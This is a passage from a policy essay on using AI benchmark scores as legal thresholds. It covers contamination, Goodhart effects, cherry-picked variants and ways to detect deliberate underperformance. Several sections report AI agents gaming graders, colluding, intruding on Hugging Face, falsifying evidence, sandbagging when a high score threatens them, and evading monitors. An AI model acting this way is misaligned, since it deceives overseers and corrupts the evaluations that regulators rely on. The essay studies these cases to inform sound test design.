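Another check is whether a measure still works on different kinds of tasks. Time horizons rest on the assumption that work that takes people longer is harder for AI. This holds fairly well for software, but the Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects got longer. Current models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they cannot transcribe a piece of music that a professional could transcribe quickly. A statute that used a time horizon to represent all office work would rest on an assumption that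 has already failed outside software.

An expert discussing Astra told the Australian magazine Information Age that a high benchmark score shows strong performance on that benchmark, but cannot by itself show that a system belongs to a new category of intelligence. This is right, but a legislature can still use a score as a threshold if the law does not claim that it shows a new category of intelligence. For example, a regulator can check whether a system "scores at least 50 per cent on the Remote Labor Index". The drafter then has to explain in the law's statement of purpose why that score matters, and a bad choice of test will be apparent from the explanation.

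### Comparing the formats

| Format | Breadth | Cost of a run | Shelf life | Closeness to legal concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed battery (Metaculus) | Four skills | Low, apart from the Turing test's judges | Most parts met within about five years | Distant |
| Human-ability profile | Ten mental abilities, nothing physical | Moderate, with marking by hand | Long, if graders renew the questions | Close for "is it general?", distant for particular harms |
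| Unfamiliar puzzles (ARC-AGI-3) | Narrow by design | About $17,000 to $50,000 for Astra | About six months | Distant |
| Time horizon | Mainly software, machine learning and cybersecurity | Typically at least one to two weeks from start to finish, plus paying people to set the human times | Needs ever longer tasks | Close for hacking and for AI that does AI research |
| GDPval | 44 desk occupations | High, with expert judges | Best model at 74 per cent by February 2026 | Close for effects on jobs |
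| Remote Labor Index | 23 freelance fields | Up to $150 per project, plus human judges | Longer, with the best at 15.8 per cent in July 2026 | Close for effects on jobs |
| Million-dollar test | One long commercial project | $100,000 at stake each time | Unknown | Close for AI that acts on its own, including fraud |

The test formats that are cheapest to run tend to be the furthest from what legislators care about. Computers can mark puzzles and exam questions, which also makes these tasks good training material, and models improve fastest on tasks of this kind. Tasks that need a human judge cost more to run, but they resemble the conduct that a law would regulate, and models have been slower to improve on them.

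For a law about general capability, the human-ability profile is the best starting point, because it is the only format here that starts from a reasoned list of what "general" should include. Its tasks are too simple to show what a system could do in the world, so the drafter should add a sample of recent paid work from several unrelated fields, with people marking the results. If the worry is that AI systems will hack or speed up AI research, a time horizon measured on hacking or AI research tasks would be more informative than either the profile or the work sample. Unfamiliar puzzles are most useful as a cross-check, because a system that does very well on published exams but poorly on new games has probably learnt those exams in particular.

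## Stopping developers and systems from inflating scores

A model can score higher without becoming more capable in general if it has learned particular exams. A developer can also raise the score by training the model for a test's format, publishing the best of many attempts, or gaining influence over the people who write the questions. In July 2026, AI agents themselves attacked the scoring.

A company benefits from a high score when it advertises a model, or when a contract pays out once a system reaches a threshold. If passing the test brings regulation, the company would rather its model failed, which calls for different safeguards. Scores can still be inflated by accident in that case. If the test questions happened to be in a modest model's training data, the model can pass and wrongly trigger the regulation.

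### Questions the system has already seen

SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of programming ability, stopped being useful partly because of contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a system's training data. OpenAI, which had published the benchmark eighteen months earlier, announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on it, and urged other developers to do the same.

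SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, each based on a real bug in one of 12 open-source projects. The model gets the bug report and the unfixed code, and its fix must pass hidden tests. But the projects publish their own fixes, so the answers were online from the start.

OpenAI became suspicious when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task required adding an option with a particular name that the problem description did not mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it had memorised the option from the project's release notes.

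The company then looked for memorised answers directly. It had GPT-5 question three other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each task for 15 turns, trying different ways to make them recall details. When a model seemed to remember a lot, a further model checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models tested could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the problem's wording, for some tasks. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 Flash did this when given only the task's identification number.

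If a model recites a test answer, that is strong evidence that it has seen the answer before, but failure to recite proves little. OpenAI points out that students who have seen an exam in advance will do better even if they haven't memorised the answers. A tester needs new questions to measure this advantage. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) tested models on about 1,000 new problems, which researchers at Scale AI wrote to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a popular public set of school mathematics problems. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8 per cent on the new problems, while many leading models showed little sign of a drop. A regulator should therefore measure the effect for each model and not assume that it is large.

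OpenAI also found that many of the benchmark's problems were faulty. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. In 59.4 per cent of them, flaws in the tests or the description made the problem extremely difficult or impossible, often because the tests rejected correct repairs. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark, so a very capable model that had never seen the answers might score no higher than around 84 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent. A model this close to the limit could gain further points by remembering what the faulty tests required.

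The remedy is to write questions privately and replace them often, which OpenAI describes as resource-intensive but increasingly necessary. Careful review also takes a lot of resources, and it still misses some faults, as it did with SWE-bench Verified, even though three experts had checked each problem before its release. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because it found much less contamination in it. After a later audit, however, OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken.

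In an Epoch AI discussion of whether benchmarks are doomed, one speaker thought it reasonable to measure the benchmarking budget as a share of AI companies' revenue. At 0.01 per cent, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would contribute $1 million a year, about seven times what clients originally paid for all 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index.

### Training for the test

Secret questions help less if a developer knows what kind of question to expect. Under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. For example, exam results usually reflect how well students understand a subject, but if students study only past papers, their results can improve without their understanding improving.

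This can happen even when the questions are not fixed. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena type any request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A formula turns the votes into a rating for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much of their final training data came from the Arena. They tested the versions on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users, and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

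| Share of training data from the Arena | Wins against a fixed opponent on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The version with the most Arena data won more than twice as often as the version with none, but its broader knowledge had not improved.

LMArena, which runs the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts marked by an AI judge, without human votes. Singh and colleagues used it because its rankings have a 98.6 per cent correlation with the Arena's. But a correlation found among existing models may not hold once developers train for one of the two tests, which is another case of Goodhart's law. The experiment shows that a model can get much better at one kind of request without getting better at others, but not how many points a company would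 gain on the Arena itself.

Arena visitors also repeat one another's requests. Of the requests that Singh and colleagues received in December 2024, 7.3 per cent appeared again word for word in January. A developer who sees many of this month's requests can therefore prepare for next month's, and a company that runs its model on its own servers sees every request the Arena sends to that model. A regulator would have the same problem, because a question is no longer secret once the tester sends it to the developer's servers.

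The tester can counter this kind of training by changing the format and subjects between rounds and comparing the results with those of a second test of the same ability. ARC-AGI's hidden puzzles serve a similar purpose. But changing the test makes scores harder to compare. A score of 60 in 2027 may not reflect the same ability as a 60 in 2026, and the tester would have to run older models on the new questions to find out.

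### The best of 27 attempts

A model's score on most tests varies slightly from one run to the next, so a developer can raise the reported score by running a test repeatedly and publishing only the best result. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let companies enter several unnamed variants of a model, see how each one scored, and release only the one they preferred. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta in March 2025, shortly before the company released Llama 4, and another 16 on the site's leaderboard for vision models.

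Suppose that all 27 variants were equally good, so that their scores differed only through random error. The standard error is the typical size of that error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a single variant has a 2.3 per cent chance of scoring more than two standard errors too high. The chance that at least one of 27 does so is 1 − 0.9772²⁷, or 46 per cent. The expected value of the highest error, in standard errors, is

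∫ x · 27 φ(x) Φ(x)²⁶ dx ≈ 2.0

where φ is the density of the normal distribution and Φ(x) is the chance that a single error is below x. The best of 27 equally good variants will therefore score, on average, about two standard errors above their true level.

Singh and colleagues tried this with two identical copies of a model from Cohere, which employs several of them and competes with Meta. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that such a difference is within the margin of error, but a company that published only the higher score would still have gained 17 points and four places. The margins were about 21 points either way. If these are 95 per cent intervals, one standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 copies would gain about 22.

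LMArena puts the gain at only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and argues that it disappears as new votes come in. This reasoning is sound because the new votes are not selected for luck. If a variant has a lucky advantage of 22 points after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 will reduce it to about 11. LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. But a legal test run only once has no later votes to correct the result.

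LMArena also says that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. This is reasonable if the variants really differ and the company sells the one it tested. But Meta had tuned its entry for the leaderboard. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Meta acknowledged this after users complained, and the ordinary version did significantly worse when Meta submitted it.

Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score and to limit the number of variants a company can test at once, for instance to three. With three equally good variants, the expected gain from picking the highest score is still about 0.85 standard errors. A regulator can eliminate this gain by letting the developer choose a variant after one set of trials and counting only a second set, though this requires extra trials. The regulator would also learn about unreleased products from a register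 of attempts, and would have to keep that information confidential.

### Developers who pay for the questions

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI created with the help of outside mathematicians. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of them, far more than any earlier model. The public then learned that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

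Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them and has access to the solutions, except those to a "holdout" set of 50. Epoch AI may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the contributing mathematicians had not known the details.

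Epoch AI, which made the test, did not accuse OpenAI of training on the problems. In a reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, it said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported the score accurately, but The Decoder quotes him saying that Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout set, which was not yet ready.

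The public version of o3 scored about 10 per cent when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. This version differed from the one in the announcement, and the set of problems had also changed, so the score does not show that OpenAI had trained on the answers.

A holdout of 50 problems can expose only a large discrepancy. For a model whose true score is 25 per cent, the standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 50), or about 6 percentage points, so any result between 13 and 37 per cent would be unsurprising. OpenAI also receives the holdout problem statements and could in principle pay experts to solve them. Even a company that keeps its promise not to train on a test can use its knowledge of the questions to decide what other training data to collect.

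For a legal test, the regulator should own the questions, and any promise not to train on them should be in writing. Companies can still pay for the test, preferably through a common fund that gives none of them access to the questions. This independence is expensive, and Epoch AI had approached several potential funders before it agreed terms with OpenAI.

### Systems that attack the scoring

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on many AI agents, some of which set out to defeat the scoring. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, more than to steal the answers. Many had received tasks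 that were impossible because of mistakes in the test and were looking for a way to pass anyway.

Some agents also falsified evidence, believing that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not set up any such check, so an improperly obtained answer would have counted as a pass.

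OpenAI says the main cause of the intrusion was an internal research prototype that it did not intend to release. Its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that models turned to misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developer did not want, to solve hard tasks. In an account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026), OpenAI also says that on 19 July five agents ran commands on the company's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

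A tester has to protect the scorer from the system as well as from its developer. Scoring should run on separate machines that the system cannot reach, and the tester should keep its own record of what the system did. People should also check a sample of the passing results. Moving the test to an outside body does not solve the problem by itself. OpenAI reports that its models and another company's sometimes went beyond the permitted scope in an evaluation that the UK's AI Security Institute began on 25 July.

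Strict isolation makes a test less realistic, because the tester cannot measure how well a system without internet access would do a job that depends on the web. The tester can simulate some websites and services, but has to pay to build and maintain the simulations.

OpenAI noticed the contamination of SWE-bench Verified partly because a model solved tasks it should have failed. A tester could use this idea by deliberately including a few unsolvable tasks. A pass on one of them would mean that an answer had leaked, the scorer was faulty or the system had cheated. However, the agents in METR's investigation often started to cheat because their tasks were impossible, so this check is suitable only for a well-secured test.

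### What secrecy costs

Secret questions are harder for developers to exploit, but Ghosh and colleagues (2026) warn in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* that private methods, code and data also make an evaluation harder for others to scrutinise. OpenAI's engineers could find the flaws in SWE-bench Verified because they could read its problems and tests. If a regulator had kept these secret, a company whose model wrote correct repairs but failed the tests might never have learnt why.

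Faulty questions can change the outcome of a legal case. Suppose the pass mark is 60 per cent and 16 per cent of the tasks are broken. A system that solves 70 per cent of the sound tasks and none of the broken ones scores about 59 per cent (0.84 × 70) and misses the threshold. A company that loses a contract payment this way would expect to see the questions and contest the marking, and so would a company that becomes subject to a costly law because of a test result. A court may be reluctant to enforce a result that the affected party had no chance to examine.

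The best compromise is to keep the questions secret until the round ends, then publish them with the answers and marking so that the developer can appeal against particular marks and outsiders can look for mistakes. The regulator has to pay for new questions each round, and developers will study the old ones to learn the format. If the regulator cannot afford to replace every question, it could keep the reused ones secret and let an independent expert inspect them for the developer under a confidentiality agreement. The rules, the scoring method and some sample questions can be public from the start.

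### A checklist for the test's rules

1. Write new questions for each round and keep them secret until it ends. Before the round, ask people who did not write the questions to attempt them, and remove any that turn out to be broken.

2. Fix the model before drawing the tasks. The developer can deposit a copy or a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model. The tester then draws tasks at random from a larger pool. The developer must report later changes to the model, and a substantial change requires a new test.

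3. Register every attempt before it starts, including attempts under other names and those that the developer later abandons. Calculate the official score only from trials that take place after the developer has chosen its variant.

4. Give custody of the questions, the scorer and the records to a body independent of the developers, and run the model on that body's machines where possible. The body also needs a legal right of access. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, but it acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside researchers affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction.

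5. Have skilled people question the system live. They should follow up weak answers, as the examiner does in Turing's imagined viva, and look for simple tasks that the system fails despite succeeding at harder ones. Examiners differ in skill and severity, so use several and keep full transcripts.

6. Rewrite some tasks with new names, numbers and layouts but the same difficulty, and compare the results. If a system scores 80 per cent on 200 ordinary tasks and 62 per cent on 200 rewritten ones, the gap is about four standard errors, and the lower score is the better guide to what the system can do. A gap of 4 points could easily be due to chance.

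## Getting full performance from a system that gains by failing

If a law imposes expensive duties on models that score 60 or more, a company whose model could score 80 would rather it scored 59. The company has no reason to aim much lower, because 59 avoids the duties just as well as 20 does and looks more plausible.

Most safeguards against inflated scores don't prevent deliberately low ones. Secret questions stop a system from passing by memory, but it can still fail them on purpose. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are hard to win without working out the rules, but easy to lose. If every developer who used a benchmark wanted a high score, a good record over several years doesn't show how well the benchmark works when a developer wants a low one. A developer can also lower its score by choosing the worst of repeated attempts. The worst of 27 equally good variants will score, on average, about two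 standard errors below their true level.

Under a burdensome threshold, a high score is therefore better evidence than a low one. A system can easily fail problems it is able to solve, but it can't solve problems beyond its ability if the test is well secured. The market also gives the regulator some help, because the company still wants customers to see a strong model. To stay under the threshold, the model would have to do well in public and badly in the official test.

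A capable system might score low for three reasons. The testers may not have brought out what it can do, which is a failure of elicitation. The developer may have submitted a limited version. Or the model may have underperformed of its own accord. The score can look the same in each case, but more work by the testers will reliably fix only the first problem.

### The elicitation gap

A model's score can depend heavily on the test set-up. At low reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard software and 98.0 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning. If the legal pass mark were 50 per cent, the law would cover the model only on the second result, although nobody had cheated in either test. In the Turing test, a persona prompt roughly doubled GPT-4.5's win rate.

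A developer who wants a low score can stop at the first set-up that works, without looking for a better one as a developer who wants a high score would, and honestly report the result. A law therefore has to specify how hard the tester must try. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI offers a starting point. According to Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI systems for deception, the code calls for high scientific and technical rigour, elicitation that minimises the risk of strategic underperformance, and safety margins in decisions about acceptable risk.

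A drafter can turn "best effort" into steps that an inspector can check. The tester should try at least as hard as a skilled customer would, or a skilled criminal if the law is about misuse. That means using the best tools and software the developer sells or uses itself, the highest reasoning setting, and several attempts at each task. The tester also needs a rule for when to stop, such as when two teams have each spent a further week on the set-up without raising the score by more than two points. Somebody may later find a better method, so even a thorough test gives only a lower bound on what the system can do.

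Cheating makes the lower bound harder to calculate. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same type of agent software. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts. A tester who counts every cheated task as a failure may underestimate the model, since it might have been able to do the task honestly, while one who counts those tasks as passes may overestimate it. It is better to close the loophole and run the task again, though this takes time.

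### Limited test versions

A developer can lower a score by submitting an early version of the model, withholding its usual tools or capping the time it may spend on a task. Safeguards can have the same effect. A model that refuses every request to break into a computer will score zero on a hacking test, however good it is at hacking.

Safeguards are a legitimate part of a product, so a law about the product's effects on customers should require testing the model with them in place. A law about dangerous abilities should also require testing without them, because a user may get around the safeguards and someone who steals the model may remove them. The score sheet should list refusals separately from failed attempts, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it.

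For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR the final model and a "railfree" version, access to the model's raw reasoning, and a guide to setting up the company's own coding software. A statute would do well to list the same items, and it would also have to give the evaluator a legal right to them. Outside testers often get less. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could see its reasoning on two of those days. Apollo cited the short testing period as one reason its results showed little about the model's alignment.

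### Models told that a high score would cost them

Several experiments have tested whether a model will do worse when success has bad consequences for it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes one in which the model's stated goal was to advance human progress through mathematical research. The model also learned that it would not be deployed if it got more than 50 per cent of its answers right. It performed worse than it did without this information, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

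The original study, Meinke and colleagues' *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), compared each model's accuracy on multiplication problems when it had reason to do well and when it had reason to do badly.

| Model | Reason to do well | Reason to do badly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 34% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 20% |
| o1 | 82% | 62% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Opus and o1 all did worse when a high score would have bad consequences for them, but only Sonnet fell from above the 50 per cent line to below it. Opus was already below the line, and o1 stayed above it.

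A newer experiment shows that the model's belief in the threat matters. Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Propensities Please*, instructed Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, to play a model that hides a goal from its developers. They then gave it ordinary data-analysis questions. In one condition, they added a note to each question saying that the task stood in for dangerous capabilities and that testers would treat a high score as a sign that the model could sabotage research. The model never underperformed without the note, but it underperformed on 43 per cent of questions with the note. It doubted the note in about half of its attempts, and in those it nearly always answered properly.

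The researchers then trained the model on invented documents that made the note credible. Doubt about the note almost disappeared, and the model underperformed on 96 per cent of the questions that included it. The model still never underperformed on questions without the note.

A real statute might have the same effect as the invented documents. Legislators publish their thresholds, newspapers report them and developers train models on the reports, so a future model could have good reason to believe that a high score brings restrictions. But the experiment also required the model to have a goal that a high score would threaten, and the researchers supplied that goal.

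Evidence that models underperform without such prompting is thin. Haroen and colleagues first tested 13 open-weight models and found none that reliably concealed its aims from testers unprompted. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) likewise found that models could sometimes underperform when prompted, but it found no evidence of them doing so spontaneously. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* lists cases in which GPT-5 underperformed to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. It also found that the goals in a model's instructions significantly influenced deceptive behaviour.

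The AI publication Transformer has since quoted Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as very worried that Astra was underperforming on safety-related tasks it disliked. His opinion is informed, but it comes without a measured rate of underperformance. For now, regulators have more reason to worry about a developer giving a model a motive to fail than about a model developing one on its own.

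### Catching underperformance

AISI and its partners tested the available detection methods in a contest, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A "red team" trained two of five models to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the organisers confirm that these two models still had the ability. The red team also gave the three honest models odd habits that might arouse suspicion. A "blue team" then had to work out which models were underperforming.

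The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the underperformers and wrongly flagging all three honest models. It was then given a further 80 hours in which it could also train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly, fewer than the 2.5 that random guessing would average.

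After training on a single correct demonstration of the task, the models that had been deliberately underperforming recovered their full scores. Some honest models also improved, so a rise in score did not show that a model had been holding back.

This is less of a problem for a law than for an investigation. If one worked example raises a model's score from 50 to 70, any buyer with permission to train the model can do the same, so a law about what the system can do should use the higher score. The legislature would then have to set a pass mark that accounts for testers training every model before the test, since training will also raise the scores of models that were not deliberately underperforming.

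The method has limits. Demonstrations from other tasks didn't work, so a broad test would need examples from every field it covers. The tasks also had clear right answers, and both underperforming models were based on Llama 3.3 70B. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model with a password may be easier to restore to full performance than one that holds back to pursue its own goal.

Another approach comes from psychologists who examine people suspected of faking an impairment. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains that someone who doesn't know the answers to a multiple-choice test will score about as well as chance, so someone who does significantly worse must know the answers in order to avoid them. On 200 questions with four options each, guessing gives 50 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 6. Guessing would produce a score of 35 or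 lower less than 1 per cent of the time.

The check did not work on small language models. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that when one of them, Llama-3-8B, was told to underperform, it favoured certain answer positions whether or not they held the right answer. A tester could look for that pattern, but the paper acknowledges that a more sophisticated model might not show it. Legal thresholds create a bigger difficulty, because a model that needs to stay below 60 per cent can score 59, which is far above chance.

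Testers can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends keeping this reasoning readable, because much of what researchers know about underperformance comes from it. But the written reasoning is becoming less informative. The Chinese news site ifeng reports that AISI found Astra could solve competition mathematics problems without writing out any steps, including problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For earlier models the limit was about six minutes.

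OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to underperform, could do so without alerting monitors designed to catch it. The company adds that it is difficult to tell deliberate failure from inability by looking at actions alone. It acknowledges in the system card that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it."

### What awareness of a test proves

A model that holds back only in tests must be able to recognise them, and current models often can. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported results from the institute's pre-release testing. In 96 per cent of cases, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

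The 96 per cent figure measures how often the model considered that it might be in a test, not how often it believed this or behaved differently as a result. The finding would hardly be surprising in a capability test, because a list of examination questions looks like an examination. People who know they are being examined usually try harder.

Other measurements use different definitions. Apollo Research found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the maximum. Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43 per cent, but it covers only transcripts in which internal signs of test awareness were connected to a choice the model made. That is closer to what a regulator needs to know. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little indication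 of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

To find out whether a model underperforms when it recognises a test, a tester has to give it the same tasks with and without signs of a test and compare the results. Suppose the model solves 59 per cent of the tasks in an obvious examination and 74 per cent when they are presented as ordinary work. The 15-point difference would be evidence of underperformance, regardless of what the model wrote about being tested. If the two scores were equal, its awareness of being tested would have had no visible effect, although it might have recognised both as tests.

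If a model often detects that it is being tested, evaluators cannot assume that it will behave the same way elsewhere on the grounds that it cannot tell the difference. For this reason, Apollo Research did not regard Astra's low rate of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way. The same caution applies to a low capability score when the model or its developer benefits from failure.

### The Volkswagen precedent

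Regulators have already dealt with a product that could detect when it was being tested. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The emissions controls worked properly during the test, but the software reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides. US and EU law already prohibited such software, which is called a defeat device.

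Regulators relied on a laboratory test with a published driving pattern, so manufacturers knew exactly how a car would be driven during the test. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had caught truck engine makers using defeat devices in the 1990s, but it did not routinely measure the emissions of diesel cars on the road.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars around California with measuring equipment on board. They reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, although both had met it in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly met the limit on the road too, which showed that it was achievable in ordinary driving.

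Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that they still emitted too much. The company admitted to the defeat device in September 2015, after the regulators refused to approve its diesels for the next model year until it explained the excess emissions. About 11 million cars worldwide had the defeat-device software. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty in the US and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of much larger sums to buy back cars and compensate owners.

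Within days of making the case public, the EPA told manufacturers that it would add tests under any conditions a driver could reasonably expect to meet. The EU began requiring road tests for new types of car in 2017. Since 2020, the European Commission has also been able to check cars already on the market and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car.

Legislators can apply the idea of a defeat device to AI. A statute could prohibit any feature that makes a system perform worse under test conditions than in normal use, unless the developer has declared and justified it. This would cover an instruction to fail, training that has the same effect, and substituting a weaker model during the test.

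The comparison is weaker for measurement. Engineers could measure a moving car's exhaust and compare the reading with a fixed limit. Nobody can measure an AI system's capability this way during ordinary use, because users may never ask it to do the hardest things it can do. Investigators could also find the instructions for cheating in Volkswagen's software, but a neural network's parameters contain no such readable instructions.

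### A checklist against low scores

1. Have the tester run the elicitation, with a stated minimum of time, money and attempts. Require the developer to hand over its own best prompts, tools and internal scores, and count the best confirmed result instead of the average across set-ups. An outside tester will still know the model less well than its developer does.

2. Give the tester permission to train the model on correct examples of the tasks before the final run, using different tasks from the ones that count. This is the most effective remedy in the published experiments. It is less use for work that no available expert or model can demonstrate, and a model might not respond to it as the ones in the auditing game did.

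3. Compare the test with real use. The tester can draw tasks from customers' work, with their consent, and check the score against what the developer tells buyers and investors. Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for moving the emphasis from tests before release to staged release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. But evidence from real use arrives after people have begun to rely on the model, and it may never include a rare or dangerous ability.

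4. Check whether the results are consistent. Warning signs include failing easy tasks while solving harder ones of the same kind, and doing much worse when a question mentions regulation. The regulator can also look at many models together. If 11 models score within two points of the line and 10 of them are just below it, chance would produce a result at least that lopsided in favour of low scores only about 0.6 per cent of the time, assuming that either side is equally likely. Each sign can have an innocent cause, since current models are uneven anyway, so it should lead to more testing and not directly to a penalty.

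5. Penalise developers who knowingly withhold ability, and protect employees who report it. The penalty has to reflect the chance of getting caught. If failing the test saves a company €50 million and the regulator detects one case in five, a fine below €250 million leaves the company better off on average. A penalty won't deter a model that underperforms without its developer's knowledge. It could also discourage developers from looking for hidden abilities, unless the law treats prompt disclosure leniently.

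6. Treat an unexplained low score as inconclusive. Suppose a model's training compute and its results on other tests predict a score of 70, with a standard error of 4, and it scores 58. The gap is three standard errors, so the regulator should ask for an explanation and further tests before accepting that the model is below the line. The developer may have a good one, such as a failed training run or a design meant for a single specialised task. Precautions such as securing the model against theft can stay in force in the meantime, but the law needs a limit on how long this can last, because an honest developer may never be able to prove that its model lacks an ability.

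## Setting the pass mark and the number of trials

Even on a secure test that brings out a system's best performance, the score contains some random error, but a legal threshold requires a yes-or-no result. If the pass mark is 50 per cent, a system that wins 43 of 100 games may count as above or below it, depending on how many trials the drafter required and who bears the burden of proof. The drafter first needs a reason for setting the pass mark at 50 per cent.

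### Which people set the line

A pass mark of "human level" means little unless the drafter specifies which people the system is compared with. Suppose adults' scores on a test follow a normal distribution with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 15. The median adult scores 60, someone at the 80th percentile about 73, and someone at the 99th about 95. A system that scores 75 would pass if the mark were set at the median or the 80th percentile, but would fall about 20 points short if it were set at the 99th.

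To represent an average adult, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They do the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions and tools, and the tester calculates what share of them the system outperforms. The education requirement presumably raises the pass mark. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the whole world's population instead. No such sample is available, so it uses a language model to estimate how everyone else would have done. That may be good enough for research, but a company could fairly object to a legal threshold based on another AI system's estimate.

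Recruits also differ in how hard they try. For *AutumnBench*, a set of problems about unfamiliar grid worlds, *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) recruited 517 people online. Their effort varied so much that the paper used the 80th percentile of 20 attempts at each problem to represent an average engaged person.

METR's time horizons compare AI systems with skilled workers. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) draws on more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, by professionals with about five years' experience. On the longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. A rule that required a system to match that success rate would therefore set the pass mark at about 51 per cent, which is lower than one might expect of a skilled worker.

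*TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing experiments, sets its pass mark at the best expert attempt on each task. It recruited 24 researchers, paid each to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and had at least two attempt every task. A pass mark set this way rises with the number of experts who attempt each task. If the experts are equally good and their scores are normally distributed, the best of two scores is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above.

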